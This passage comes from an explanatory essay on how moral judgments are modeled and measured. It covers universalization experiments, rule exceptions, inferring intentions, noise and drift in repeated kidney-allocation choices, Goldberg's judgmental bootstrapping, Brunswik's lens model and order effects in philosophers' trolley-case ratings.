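4. Judge the act less acceptable, even for one person, the worse the imagined world in which they all act.

In symbols,

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

Here U(n) is the total welfare of everyone affected when n people act, and nᵢ is the number of interested parties. The number τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgment, and β sets which way people lean when there is no difference.

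Levine and colleagues test the idea on threshold problems, where an action is harmless if a few people do it but harmful if many do. Their example is a powerful new fishing hook. Suppose a lake can support seven users of the hook, each adding 1 unit of welfare, but with eight or more the fish die out and total welfare falls to −6. Let τ be 0.5 and β be 0. The welfare figures and both settings are invented. One fisherman is thinking of using the hook, and nobody else will use it. The table gives the probability, under each of three models, that a person judges his use of the hook acceptable.

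| People who want to use the hook | Universalization | Actual outcome | Pessimistic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The actual-outcome model compares the world as it is with the world plus one more user, so the number of people who want the hook but don't use it makes no difference. The pessimistic model assumes that everyone who wants the hook will use it, then calculates the effect of one more user. That user ruins the lake if seven others use the hook, but changes nothing if ten do, because the fish are already gone. Only under universalization is the lone user's action most wrong when far more people want to use the hook than the lake can support.

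In the experiment, twenty vacationers fish a lake sustainably until the new hook appears. The hook would do no harm if fewer than three people used it, but would certainly destroy the fish population if more than seven did. John wants to use it and has asked the others whether they are interested too. Levine and colleagues varied the number who were interested. They made it clear that the others would not actually use the hook, and excluded participants who did not accept this. Participants' judgments followed the number of interested people as universalization predicts, which counted against both outcome models and against a model in which people only check whether a rule forbids the hook.

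Participants might instead have been inferring a norm. If many vacationers want to use the hook but none of them does, participants might infer that the vacationers think it wrong, and defer to them. But someone relying only on the vacationers' disapproval would have no reason to consider how many hook users the lake can support. In a further experiment, Levine and colleagues found that this number did affect participants' judgments.

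These results are good evidence that people who accept the premise can reason this way and do so without prompting. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens outside the experiment, where someone who sees nineteen neighbors interested in the same hook could reasonably expect them to use it. Levine and colleagues do not claim that universalization is the main source of moral judgment. People don't need it to see what is wrong with armed robbery, because even a single robbery harms someone.

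Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews two related procedures. In virtual bargaining, people work out what everyone would agree to if they could negotiate. In we-reasoning, they consider what the group should do jointly. These can be hard to tell apart from universalization, partly because the answer to "what if everyone felt free to do that?" depends on what "that" is. When ten people want the hook, they would ruin the lake if they all felt free to use it, but might not if they all felt free to use it on seven days out of ten. People negotiating could well agree to the same terms. The question doesn't specify how a person describes the act to themselves, so a researcher has to find out or assume a description.

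Le Pargneux also describes a theory that relates such procedures to each other much as Marr would. In this theory, moral thinking aims at the agreement people would reach by bargaining, and simple rules, calculations of outcomes and imagined bargains are ways of approximating that agreement with more or less effort.

### When people allow a rule to be broken

Customers at a deli are supposed to wait their turn. Most of us would let someone who dropped his soup spoon ask for another without queuing again, but wouldn't let him skip the line to buy a soda. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied how people decide which exceptions to allow. They wrote 25 scenarios about lines at a deli, a bathroom and airport security, and kept the answers of 301 of 407 participants after an attention check.

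Participants judged whether it was acceptable for each person to cut in line. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how cutting would affect the cutter, the people at the front, middle and back of the line, and everyone in line combined. They then answered a question about universalization, which was how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in this situation cut.

Awad and colleagues propose that people judge by a fast route or a slow one. On the fast route, they recognize the situation and apply the rule. On the slow route, they estimate the effects of cutting in line, or of letting everyone in that situation cut, and then decide whether the rule should give way. The model is a three-layer diagram in which facts about the scenario, such as the place and the reason for cutting, feed into a person's estimates, which feed into the verdict. An arrow straight from the facts to the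 verdict represents the fast route.

The answer to the universalization question correlated more strongly with the verdict than any other rating did. The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect. Both results fit the slow route, but a correlation doesn't show whether the rating or the verdict came first. Someone who has already decided that cutting is wrong may then rate its consequences as bad.

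Awad and colleagues asked half the participants for ratings before verdicts and the other half for the reverse. The order made no detectable difference to the verdicts in any scenario. They conjecture that participants had already estimated the effects when they gave their verdicts, so the rating questions added nothing. But the order would also make no difference if the estimates played no part in the verdicts.

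Awad and colleagues rule out a simple rule because approval was graded. "Never cut" should produce near-unanimous disapproval, and "cut only if you don't want the main service" should sort the scenarios into two groups. Instead, many scenarios divided the participants. This counts against everyone using the same rule in the same way, but it doesn't show that any individual was weighing things up, because people with different rigid rules would also divide. Awad and colleagues themselves note that people may disagree about what a deli line's main service is.

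The evidence for the fast route is weaker. Verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom, which led Awad and colleagues to draw an arrow directly from place to verdict. But the difference may come from the reasons for cutting in line, which also varied by place. For example, no one in the deli had a flight leaving in 20 minutes. The study also didn't measure how fast people thought. Awad and colleagues say that universalization is probably slow and effortful, but that this still needs testing.

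### Inferring what someone meant to do

The purpose of cutting in line or using a fishing hook is obvious. In other cases, people have to work out what someone was trying to do before they can judge him. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how they might do this in trolley problems, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes.

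The model starts from a causal diagram of the act, its effects, and which effects lead to which others. It treats the agent as choosing whatever best serves his desires, which makes it possible to reason backward from the choice:

P(desires | act) ∝ P(act | desires) × P(desires)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a trolley is heading for a man's brother, and the man diverts it toward two strangers. Before seeing this, an observer thought it equally likely that he was impartial and that he put his brother first. An impartial man would divert the trolley 5% of the time, perhaps by mistake, and a partial one 90% of the time. The probability that he is partial is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. (These numbers are invented.)

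The next step is to identify which effects the agent intended. Roughly, an effect is intended if the agent would have chosen differently had the act not produced it. Suppose someone diverts a trolley from five people onto a track where one person stands. He would still have diverted it if that one person could have jumped clear, so the death is a side effect. He would have left the switch alone if the five had been safe anyway, so he intended to save them. By contrast, someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body would have had no reason to push if the man was going to miss the track, so the pusher intended the trolley to hit the man. Whether the act is permissible then depends on both the intended effects and the overall result.

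Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the model to explain people's judgments of intention and permissibility in familiar and new trolley problems. Most people judge the switch and bridge cases differently. The obvious alternative, a model that only counts deaths, can't explain this difference because one person dies and five live in both cases.

The inference depends on how someone draws the diagram. The pusher needed the man's body to stop the trolley, but he might have been glad if the man had survived. If the diagram treats being hit and dying as separate effects, the test classifies the death as unintended. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and fitting the model to more judgments won't show which diagram is right.

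People may also take the steps in the opposite order, judging the result before the intention. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable program, knowing that it will affect the environment but not caring. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally when the effect was harmful, but most said he did not help it intentionally when the effect was beneficial. The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, so people's disapproval of the result seems to affect whether they say he acted intentionally. A model that always goes from intention to verdict would need another explanation for this finding.

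### Response times and mental load

Response times can provide evidence of the mental steps behind a judgment. If judging an act morally already involves thinking about everyone, people who have just done so should be quicker to answer a question about everyone. *The Importance of Moral Construal* (2012) found this in an experiment where participants evaluated actions in either moral or pragmatic terms and then judged universality, roughly whether the same goes for everybody. The universality judgment took 1,254 milliseconds on average after a moral evaluation and 1,443 after a pragmatic one. The difference held even for actions that participants had rated as morally neutral.

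That result fits universalization, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people have learned that moral rules apply to everyone and recall this without imagining any consequences. Participants also made the moral evaluations faster, so they may just have been answering faster in general. Varying the number of interested parties, as in the fishing experiment, is a sharper test because only certain mental procedures use that number.

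Another approach is to give people a second task while they judge, such as watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. This should disrupt a procedure that takes effort more than an automatic one. Joshua Greene and others reported in 2008 that such a task slowed people down when they approved of harming one person to save several, but not when they disapproved. The task did not change how often they approved, so verdicts alone would not have revealed its effect.

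The same method could test the guess that universalization takes effort. If it does, participants busy with a second task should give less weight to how many vacationers want the hook. If they give it just as much weight, they may be using a shortcut, such as a rule of thumb that an act is wrong if many people are tempted to do it.

### Stated and fitted weights

Asking people how they decided would be simpler. In their first study, Levine and colleagues described various wrongs and offered participants four explanations of why each was wrong. For threshold problems, participants found "If everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" convincing in 77% of responses. They found unfairness convincing in 32%, harm to someone in 20%, and the failure to help more people in 9%.

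However, participants also accepted the universalization explanation in 52% of responses about plain harms such as hitting someone. It is doubtful that half of them condemned the hitting by imagining a world where everyone hits people. People can recognize a good reason for a verdict they reached in some other way.

*Moral Change or Noise?* compares what people say about their choices with models fitted to those choices. Only 132 participants finished all five sessions of kidney choices, so they were probably unusually patient. They rated how much each of the eight features influenced them, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers estimated each feature's actual influence with Shapley values, which divide a model's predictions among its features according to how much each contributes.

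The scores disagreed most with the fitted models for participants who answered repeated pairs most consistently. They relied on very few features but reported that several mattered. The difference between groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the groups did not clearly differ in how well their rankings or written strategies matched the models.

Part of the gap may come from the scale rather than from people not knowing their own minds. Scores ran from 0 to 3, ignoring direction, and the researchers converted them to shares of the total. A participant who gave life years a 3 and each of the other seven features a 1 would have reported that life years made up only 30% of her decision. She could not report that life years were ten times as important as any other feature, short of giving other features a zero.

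A gap can also arise in Ruth's case. She can truthfully say that dependents matter to her, but if most pairs differ by five life years or more, dependents will seldom affect her choices, and a weighted sum fitted to those choices will give them little influence. The gap arises because she is reporting her rule, while the fitted weight also depends on the pairs she was shown.

### What weighted sums missed in twenty interviews

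*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with twenty members of the American public, who explained their choices as they made them. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee and judged three pairs of patients. The researchers designed the first pair so that two features the participant had called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and earlier participants had often changed their answers to them.

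Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before counting it. Several had heard in the introduction that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and they counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range. One participant dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter and decided by life years. Another described a rule very like Ruth's, in which life years came first and dependents counted only if the life years were close.

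Other participants awarded points. One gave a patient three points for dependents, life years and normal weight, gave the other patient two, and then said that dependents and life years counted for more. Another went by time on the waiting list when they thought the patients' advantages canceled out. A weighted sum could reproduce many of these choices without resembling the steps that led to them.

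Some of the evidence against weighted sums is less convincing. One participant reported putting more weight on waiting time in the third pair than in the second because the patients were closer on everything else. The researchers treat this as a feature's importance changing with context. But even with fixed weights, waiting time is more likely to decide the choice when the other differences are small, so the participant may have been describing this larger role and not a change in weight.

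Participants in the interviews also gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that he wouldn't look after the new kidney. Others held him responsible for what he had already done. A model could assign drinking the same weight for both groups. Asking about a patient who used to drink heavily but has completed treatment would help to tell them apart, since his recovery should ease the first group's concern but doesn't change the past behavior that the second group holds against him.

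Four of the twenty participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then found themselves using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A researcher who had only the original answer would conclude that this participant rejected working hours as a feature, while the choice alone would suggest that the participant accepted it.

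At the end, the researchers described several strategies, and many participants said that weighing the features was closest to their own. But they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. The comments they made while choosing were more informative, though having to justify each choice aloud may have made them more methodical than someone clicking through sixty pairs.

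### Similar verdicts, different motives

If a good fit doesn't identify the procedure in people, it shouldn't do so in a machine either. Some researchers use large language models, which are programs trained on text to produce text, as stand-ins for human participants. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested whether models that reproduce people's moral verdicts also reproduce the motives people see behind an act.

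In the story, a physician learns of fraudulent billing and, depending on the version, keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People in two published samples, of 125 and 742, had rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and hostility toward a colleague. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five language models released in 2024 and 2025, instructing them to answer as people with demographic profiles like those in the human samples.

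The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated strongly with the human averages, at 0.90 to 0.95 in the comparison with the smaller sample. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated the silent physician and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 6.

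The motives differed more. This table shows how much the average rating changes, on the same scale, when the physician reports the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
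| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud and attributed the reporting to duty. They did not think the physician was more eager to help, and they suspected more hostility. Every model, however, rated the physician as more eager to help. DeepSeek-V3 is the most telling case because its character ratings changed much as people's did, but its ratings for helpfulness and hostility did not.

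The models also differed from people in how the motives related to the verdict. People who saw more hostility in the physician rated the physician's character lower, with a coefficient of about −0.13 to −0.15. For most of the models the coefficients were nearer zero, from −0.07 to +0.01, and the difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five. This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because the models often gave the highest possible ratings, which leaves little variation for estimating a relationship. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the same duty rating every time in two of the four versions.

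Wu and Dreher caution that these results do not show how people or models arrived at their answers. Participants rated motives and character together, so they may have inferred hostility from a low opinion of the physician, as Knobe's chairman case would suggest. The motive ratings, like the verdicts, are outputs. They show that these models are poor stand-ins for people in a study of motives, but a model that matched both people's verdicts and their motive ratings could still have produced them in a quite different way than people do.

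## Random error, and why a model of a person can be steadier than the person

People don't always give the same answer when they choose between the same two kidney patients more than once. Someone may pick patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, though nothing about either patient has changed. If such reversals follow no pattern, they are random error, also called noise. A model fitted to hundreds of a person's choices averages out much of this noise, so its prediction may be a better guide to the person's views than the answer they give on a particular day.

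### The same patients on different days

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study of choices between kidney patients and 82 for another. Each study had up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients from left to right, which made the repeats harder to recognize. Many people dropped out, so the results cover only those who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

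Three of the six pairs were easy, and the other three were meant to divide people. In the second study, participants gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the divisive ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered every pair the same way each time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports a larger study, with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session showed the same six pairs of patients twice. In two of the pairs, one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other, while in the two with the most conflict, the features split four against four. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often when the features conflicted least.

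Both studies use the same measure:

response stability = (times the person gave their more frequent answer) / (times they saw the pair)

Someone who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 showings has a response stability of 0.8 and a response instability of 0.2. (One sentence in *Moral Change or Noise?* describes stability as the share of answers that deviate from the usual one, but its formula is the one above.)

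Stability can't fall below 0.5, and even someone who flipped a coin for each answer would average about 0.66 over six showings, because one answer usually comes up more than half the time. The measure also makes people look more consistent than a simple retest would. Someone with a 90% chance of giving their usual answer each time will give conflicting answers on two showings 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

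Haste is a poor explanation for participants' unusual answers. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, and participants went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so they can't have noticed many misclicks. On the divisive pairs, their unusual answers also took longer than their usual ones, with averages of 13.7 and 9.1 seconds for one pair.

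The gap between the two patients' totals, under the weights fitted to each participant, predicted stability better than the number of differences between the patients. One easy pair and one divisive pair both differed on all five features, yet stability was 99% for the easy pair and 86% for the divisive one. For the divisive pairs, the rank correlation between the gap and stability was 0.54. An erratic participant tends to get small fitted weights, which would make every pair look close, but Boerstler and colleagues had rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size.

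*Moral Change or Noise?* also found more instability on pairs that were difficult in this sense, and it concludes that the instability is not just random noise, but that doesn't follow. Under the choice rule described earlier, a close call is little better than a coin flip, whereas a weighted sum of 4 gives the favored patient a 98% chance of being chosen. Random noise alone would therefore reverse close calls often and easy ones rarely, so the observed pattern fits noise as well as it fits any richer account of the participants' thinking.

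The close calls that reveal most about a person's weights are also the ones people answer least consistently, which makes the weights harder to estimate. Researchers can repeat such pairs, but each repeat takes the place of a new pair.

### Whether the weights change too

Repeated pairs make up only a small part of each session. To use the other answers as well, the researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. *Moral Change or Noise?* then compares the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs:

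model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Stability is 1 when the models make identical predictions and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

Two models of the same person can disagree even if the person never changes, because a few dozen answers don't determine the weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with an imaginary participant who follows a fixed rule. In the second study, the rule gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of dependents, and continues down a list. Models fitted to different sessions of this participant's answers agreed on only about 89% of all possible pairs, compared with about 80% for real participants.

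Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But the imaginary participant never has a lapse, and lapses alone would make a real person's models differ more between sessions. A fairer comparison would use an imaginary participant with fixed weights who wavers on close cases as often as real people do.

They also found it surprising that models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, not much less than the 80% for models of different sessions with the same person. But they fitted each model of a person to all of that person's sessions, and each model of a session to that session alone. The smaller samples lower the 80% figure, so the real gap is probably wider.

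The time between sessions gives better evidence of change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (the rank correlation between time gap and agreement was −0.12). A constant level of noise would not produce this decline, so some participants' weights probably did drift, although the effect is small.

Unsteady people are harder to predict. The researchers split the 404 participants at the median on both kinds of stability. Neural networks fitted to each person separately had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a language model fitted to everyone's pooled answers, but that model made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

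For people who were unstable on both measures, the personal models also became less accurate as time passed after training. This happened for three of the four sessions used for training. Constant noise would keep the error rate high but level, so a rising error rate is another sign of drift, unless these participants were becoming more careless.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Psychologists were studying inconsistent judgment long before anyone modeled people's choices about kidney allocation. Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) considers clinicians who make predictions, such as whether a caller to a suicide prevention center will attempt suicide. Boredom, fatigue and illness cause a clinician to rate identical cases differently on different days, which can only make the predictions less accurate.

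Goldberg's remedy was to have the clinician rate many cases described by the same numerical features, fit a weighted sum of those features to the ratings, and use this formula in the clinician's place. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. The fitting doesn't use the true outcomes. Lapses in different directions largely cancel out across many cases, so the fitted weights mostly reflect what the clinician does consistently. The formula then applies those weights the same way every time.

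Goldberg tested whether a model of a person's judgments could be more accurate than the person. He used 29 clinical psychologists who had each tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients, in a set of 861, by their scores on a personality questionnaire. He measured accuracy as the correlation between ratings and the patients' actual diagnoses, which averaged 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models of them. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the models more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When he fitted each model to a seventh of the cases and tested it on the rest, 79% were still more accurate.

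Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better, with a correlation of 0.35. Modeling this average judge brought no further improvement (the correlation was 0.33), presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

Neither method can remove a mistake that the judges make consistently. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the model will weight it wrongly too. If a clinician always reads too much into one score, the formula will give that score too much weight. If a surgeon always favors patients he likes, the formula would favor them too, as long as it had a feature for how much he likes them.

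The reason the models outperform the judges is also in some doubt. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that weighted sums with random weights outperform real judges too, provided each feature counts in the right direction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he argued that giving every feature equal weight also works well. Neither kind of formula uses the judge's own weights, so part of a fitted model's advantage may come from adding up sensible features consistently.

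This matters less to a hospital that only wants accurate diagnoses than to someone who wants to model a particular surgeon's moral views. An equal-weights formula for allocating kidneys would be perfectly steady, but it wouldn't represent the surgeon's views. Not every model is steady, either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models gave conflicting verdicts on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when given the same text again.

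### The lens model equation

A clinician's lapses lower his accuracy, but he may also notice things that a weighted sum misses. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model lets us compare the two effects. It treats a judge as seeing the truth only through a set of cues. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes an early example in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four aspects of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47.

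Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the judgments and another to the criterion, which is the outcome the judge is trying to predict. In the inkblot study the criterion was the IQ score. The lens model equation is then

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

where

- rₐ, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as he should.
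- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and its own weighted sum, which measures how predictable the criterion is from the cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and their weighted sum, which measures how consistently the judge follows a weighted sum.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, one in the criterion and the other in the judgments.

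The model of the judge follows its own weights perfectly and uses nothing else, so its accuracy is just G × Rₑ. Suppose that G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

| | C = 0 | C = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First term, 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Second term, C × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.432 | 0.576 |
| Accuracy of the model, 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

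If C is 0, the judge's departures from his weighted sum are useless, and the model is more accurate than he is. If C is 0.3, some of those departures are in the right direction because he has noticed something the model lacks, perhaps a missing feature or a combination of features that a weighted sum can't express. He is then more accurate than the model despite his lapses. With these numbers, the two are equally accurate when C is 0.225.

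Goldberg's psychologists fell below that kind of threshold. Their averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. Departing from their weighted sums lowered the first term by about 0.07, and whatever else they noticed added only about 0.045 through the second.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 judgment tasks and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their models. They calculated the models' accuracy as G × Rₑ and did not test the models on new cases. The average C was 0.05, but it was 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. The models were still more accurate on average in both kinds of task.

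The kidney studies gave laypeople a ready-made list of features, and models tend to have their largest advantage over people under that condition. A surgeon who examines and talks to his patients is more likely to know something the list omits, so results from laypeople may exaggerate how well a model would do compared with him.

### Ethics has no later diagnosis

Goldberg could compare ratings with diagnoses, but researchers have no comparable record of who ought to have received a kidney. Using how long each patient lived after the transplant as the criterion would assume that only years of life count, which is part of what people disagree about. Karelaia and Hogarth had to leave out studies that lacked a criterion, because Rₛ is the only term on the right of the equation that researchers can calculate without one. A low Rₛ shows that the surgeon departs from his weighted sum, but without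 C nobody can tell whether he does so because he is tired or because he is perceptive.

The person's own later judgment could replace the criterion. Researchers would have the surgeon quickly choose one patient from each of many pairs and fit a model to those choices. Some weeks later, he would judge the same pairs again with full information and as much time as he wanted, without seeing his first answers or the model's. The researchers could then check whether the model or his quick choices agreed more often with his later ones.

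Suppose he does this for 1,000 pairs. In 950 of them the model's features cover everything he cares about, and the model always picks the patient he chooses on reflection. In the other 50, something outside the features decides the matter, and the model is always wrong. When choosing quickly, he slips at random on a tenth of each group. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | Ordinary pairs | Unusual pairs | Total |
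|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Quick choice matches his later one | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Model matches his later choice | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Quick choice and model disagree | 95 | 45 | 140 |

The model is more accurate overall, but the surgeon is right in 45 of the 140 disagreements, or about a third. If the model replaced him, it would match his reflective choice 950 times. If he instead reconsidered the 140 disagreements and settled each as he would on reflection, he would match it 995 times. The remaining five are unusual pairs in which he slipped and made the same wrong choice as the model, so no disagreement prompted him to reconsider. This supports Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal that he should treat a disagreement as a reason to think again rather than as a correction.

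Neither kidney study ran such a test. Both compared each answer with the participant's most frequent answer, which may not be the most careful one. Someone might decide by life years on most days and stop to think about the dependents only once. The measure would count that one thoughtful answer as the deviation. Participants took longer to give unusual answers, which fits this explanation, but they could also have been hesitating over a close call.

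A later judgment is not a perfect standard either. The surgeon may remember his first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. His reflective choices will also contain some noise, which researchers could estimate by asking him a third time. Most importantly, agreement with his later judgment shows only that a choice fits his settled views, so a surgeon who sincerely believes that rich patients deserve kidneys more would get a perfect score if he consistently favored them.

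### Noise, indifference and changes of mind

Suppose two people see the same pair of patients ten times and give these answers:

- Person 1: A A A A A A A B B B
- Person 2: A B A A A B A A B A

Both have a response stability of 0.7, but the first person seems to have changed their mind after the seventh showing, while the second seems to waver. If someone gives seven As and three Bs in random order, the chance that all the Bs come last is 1 in 120. For a single person, such a sequence is fairly good evidence of a change, but a study with hundreds of participants and six repeated pairs will produce a few by chance.

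Person 2 may not be making mistakes. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, a person who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently on different days without changing their view. McElfresh and colleagues' coin-flip option lets people express indifference. Researchers who always force a choice record it as if it were noise. A hospital would still need a fair way to choose between the patients, because the outcome matters to them.

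A lasting change can be hard to interpret too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants with high response stability relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and looking for a shortcut. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case their later choices reflect their views better than their earlier ones. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the researchers conclude that they can't tell which is right without knowing people's reasons.

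They also say that the people who were unstable on both measures substantially changed how they weighted features over time, but this is less certain than it sounds. Their measure of change adds up the squared differences between each session's model and the next, so it can only rise. It would rise even for someone with fixed weights, because noisy answers make the fitted weights vary between sessions.

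Researchers need to know why a person's answers vary before they can decide how to use them. If the answers are just noisy, the best estimate of the person's weights uses all of them equally. If the person has changed their mind, recent answers should count for more. Suppose someone gives each dependent a weight of 0.8 in the first week, then decides that dependents shouldn't matter and gives them no weight in the second. A model fitted to both weeks might give each dependent a weight of about 0.4. The model would be perfectly steady, but it would represent a view the person never held.

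Asking people why they changed their answer helps, but they may make up a reason for a reversal that happened by chance. Researchers can test the reason on new pairs of patients. If the surgeon says he no longer thinks dependents should count, then whether a patient has dependents should stop affecting his choices, both today and next week. If he still favors patients with dependents, he either invented the reason or hasn't managed to act on it.

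## Systematic error, and when the cause of a judgment counts against it

Averaging many choices removes random lapses, but not a mistake that someone makes every time. Such a mistake is a systematic error, or bias, in which judgments depart from a stated standard in a consistent pattern. Sound principles also produce consistent patterns, so researchers who claim to have found a bias have to say which standard the judgments depart from. It also matters whether the people who made the judgments accept that standard.

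### Order and wording

The order in which people read about diverting a trolley and pushing a man in front of one affects their judgments, yet hardly anyone thinks that diverting the trolley becomes worse because the reader has just thought about the push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Their cases concerned harm as a means or a side effect, acts and omissions, and moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver is more to blame if he happens to kill someone.

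When earlier experiments showed that irrelevant factors sway laypeople, some philosophers replied that trained experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this argument the expertise defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested it under conditions favorable to the experts in a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*.

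The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). This table shows how many gave both acts the same rating.

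| Pair of cases | Switch read first | Switch read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Order mainly affected the ratings of Switch, which averaged 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. People who had just condemned a push apparently carried some of that disapproval over to Switch. Because the order was random, the 21-point gap in the top row means that at least a fifth of those participants would have compared the two acts differently if they had read them in the other order.

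Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was no smaller. The effect was also not detectably smaller for philosophers, for people who knew the trolley problem, or for those who said they already had a stable opinion about it. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same in one order and 56% did in the other. This difference was larger than among other philosophers, though the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

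The effect on general principles is less certain. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Switch second. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, respectively.

The standard here is that a judgment should not depend on a feature the person rejects as a reason. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not ask participants whether they rejected order as a reason, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending it. Someone meeting the cases for the first time could reasonably be affected by order, because the first case may teach them something. A reader who starts with Push may realize that the man on the sidetrack has as much to complain about as the hiker, and judge Switch more harshly for that reason. This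 defense fits badly with philosophers who had known the cases for years and claimed to have settled views. It also doesn't explain why people who had read both cases by the end still disagreed depending on which they had read first.

An order effect is a reason to be less confident in both answers, because it doesn't show which order leads to the better judgment. Reading Push first may make people too harsh on Switch, or reading Switch first may make them too lenient.

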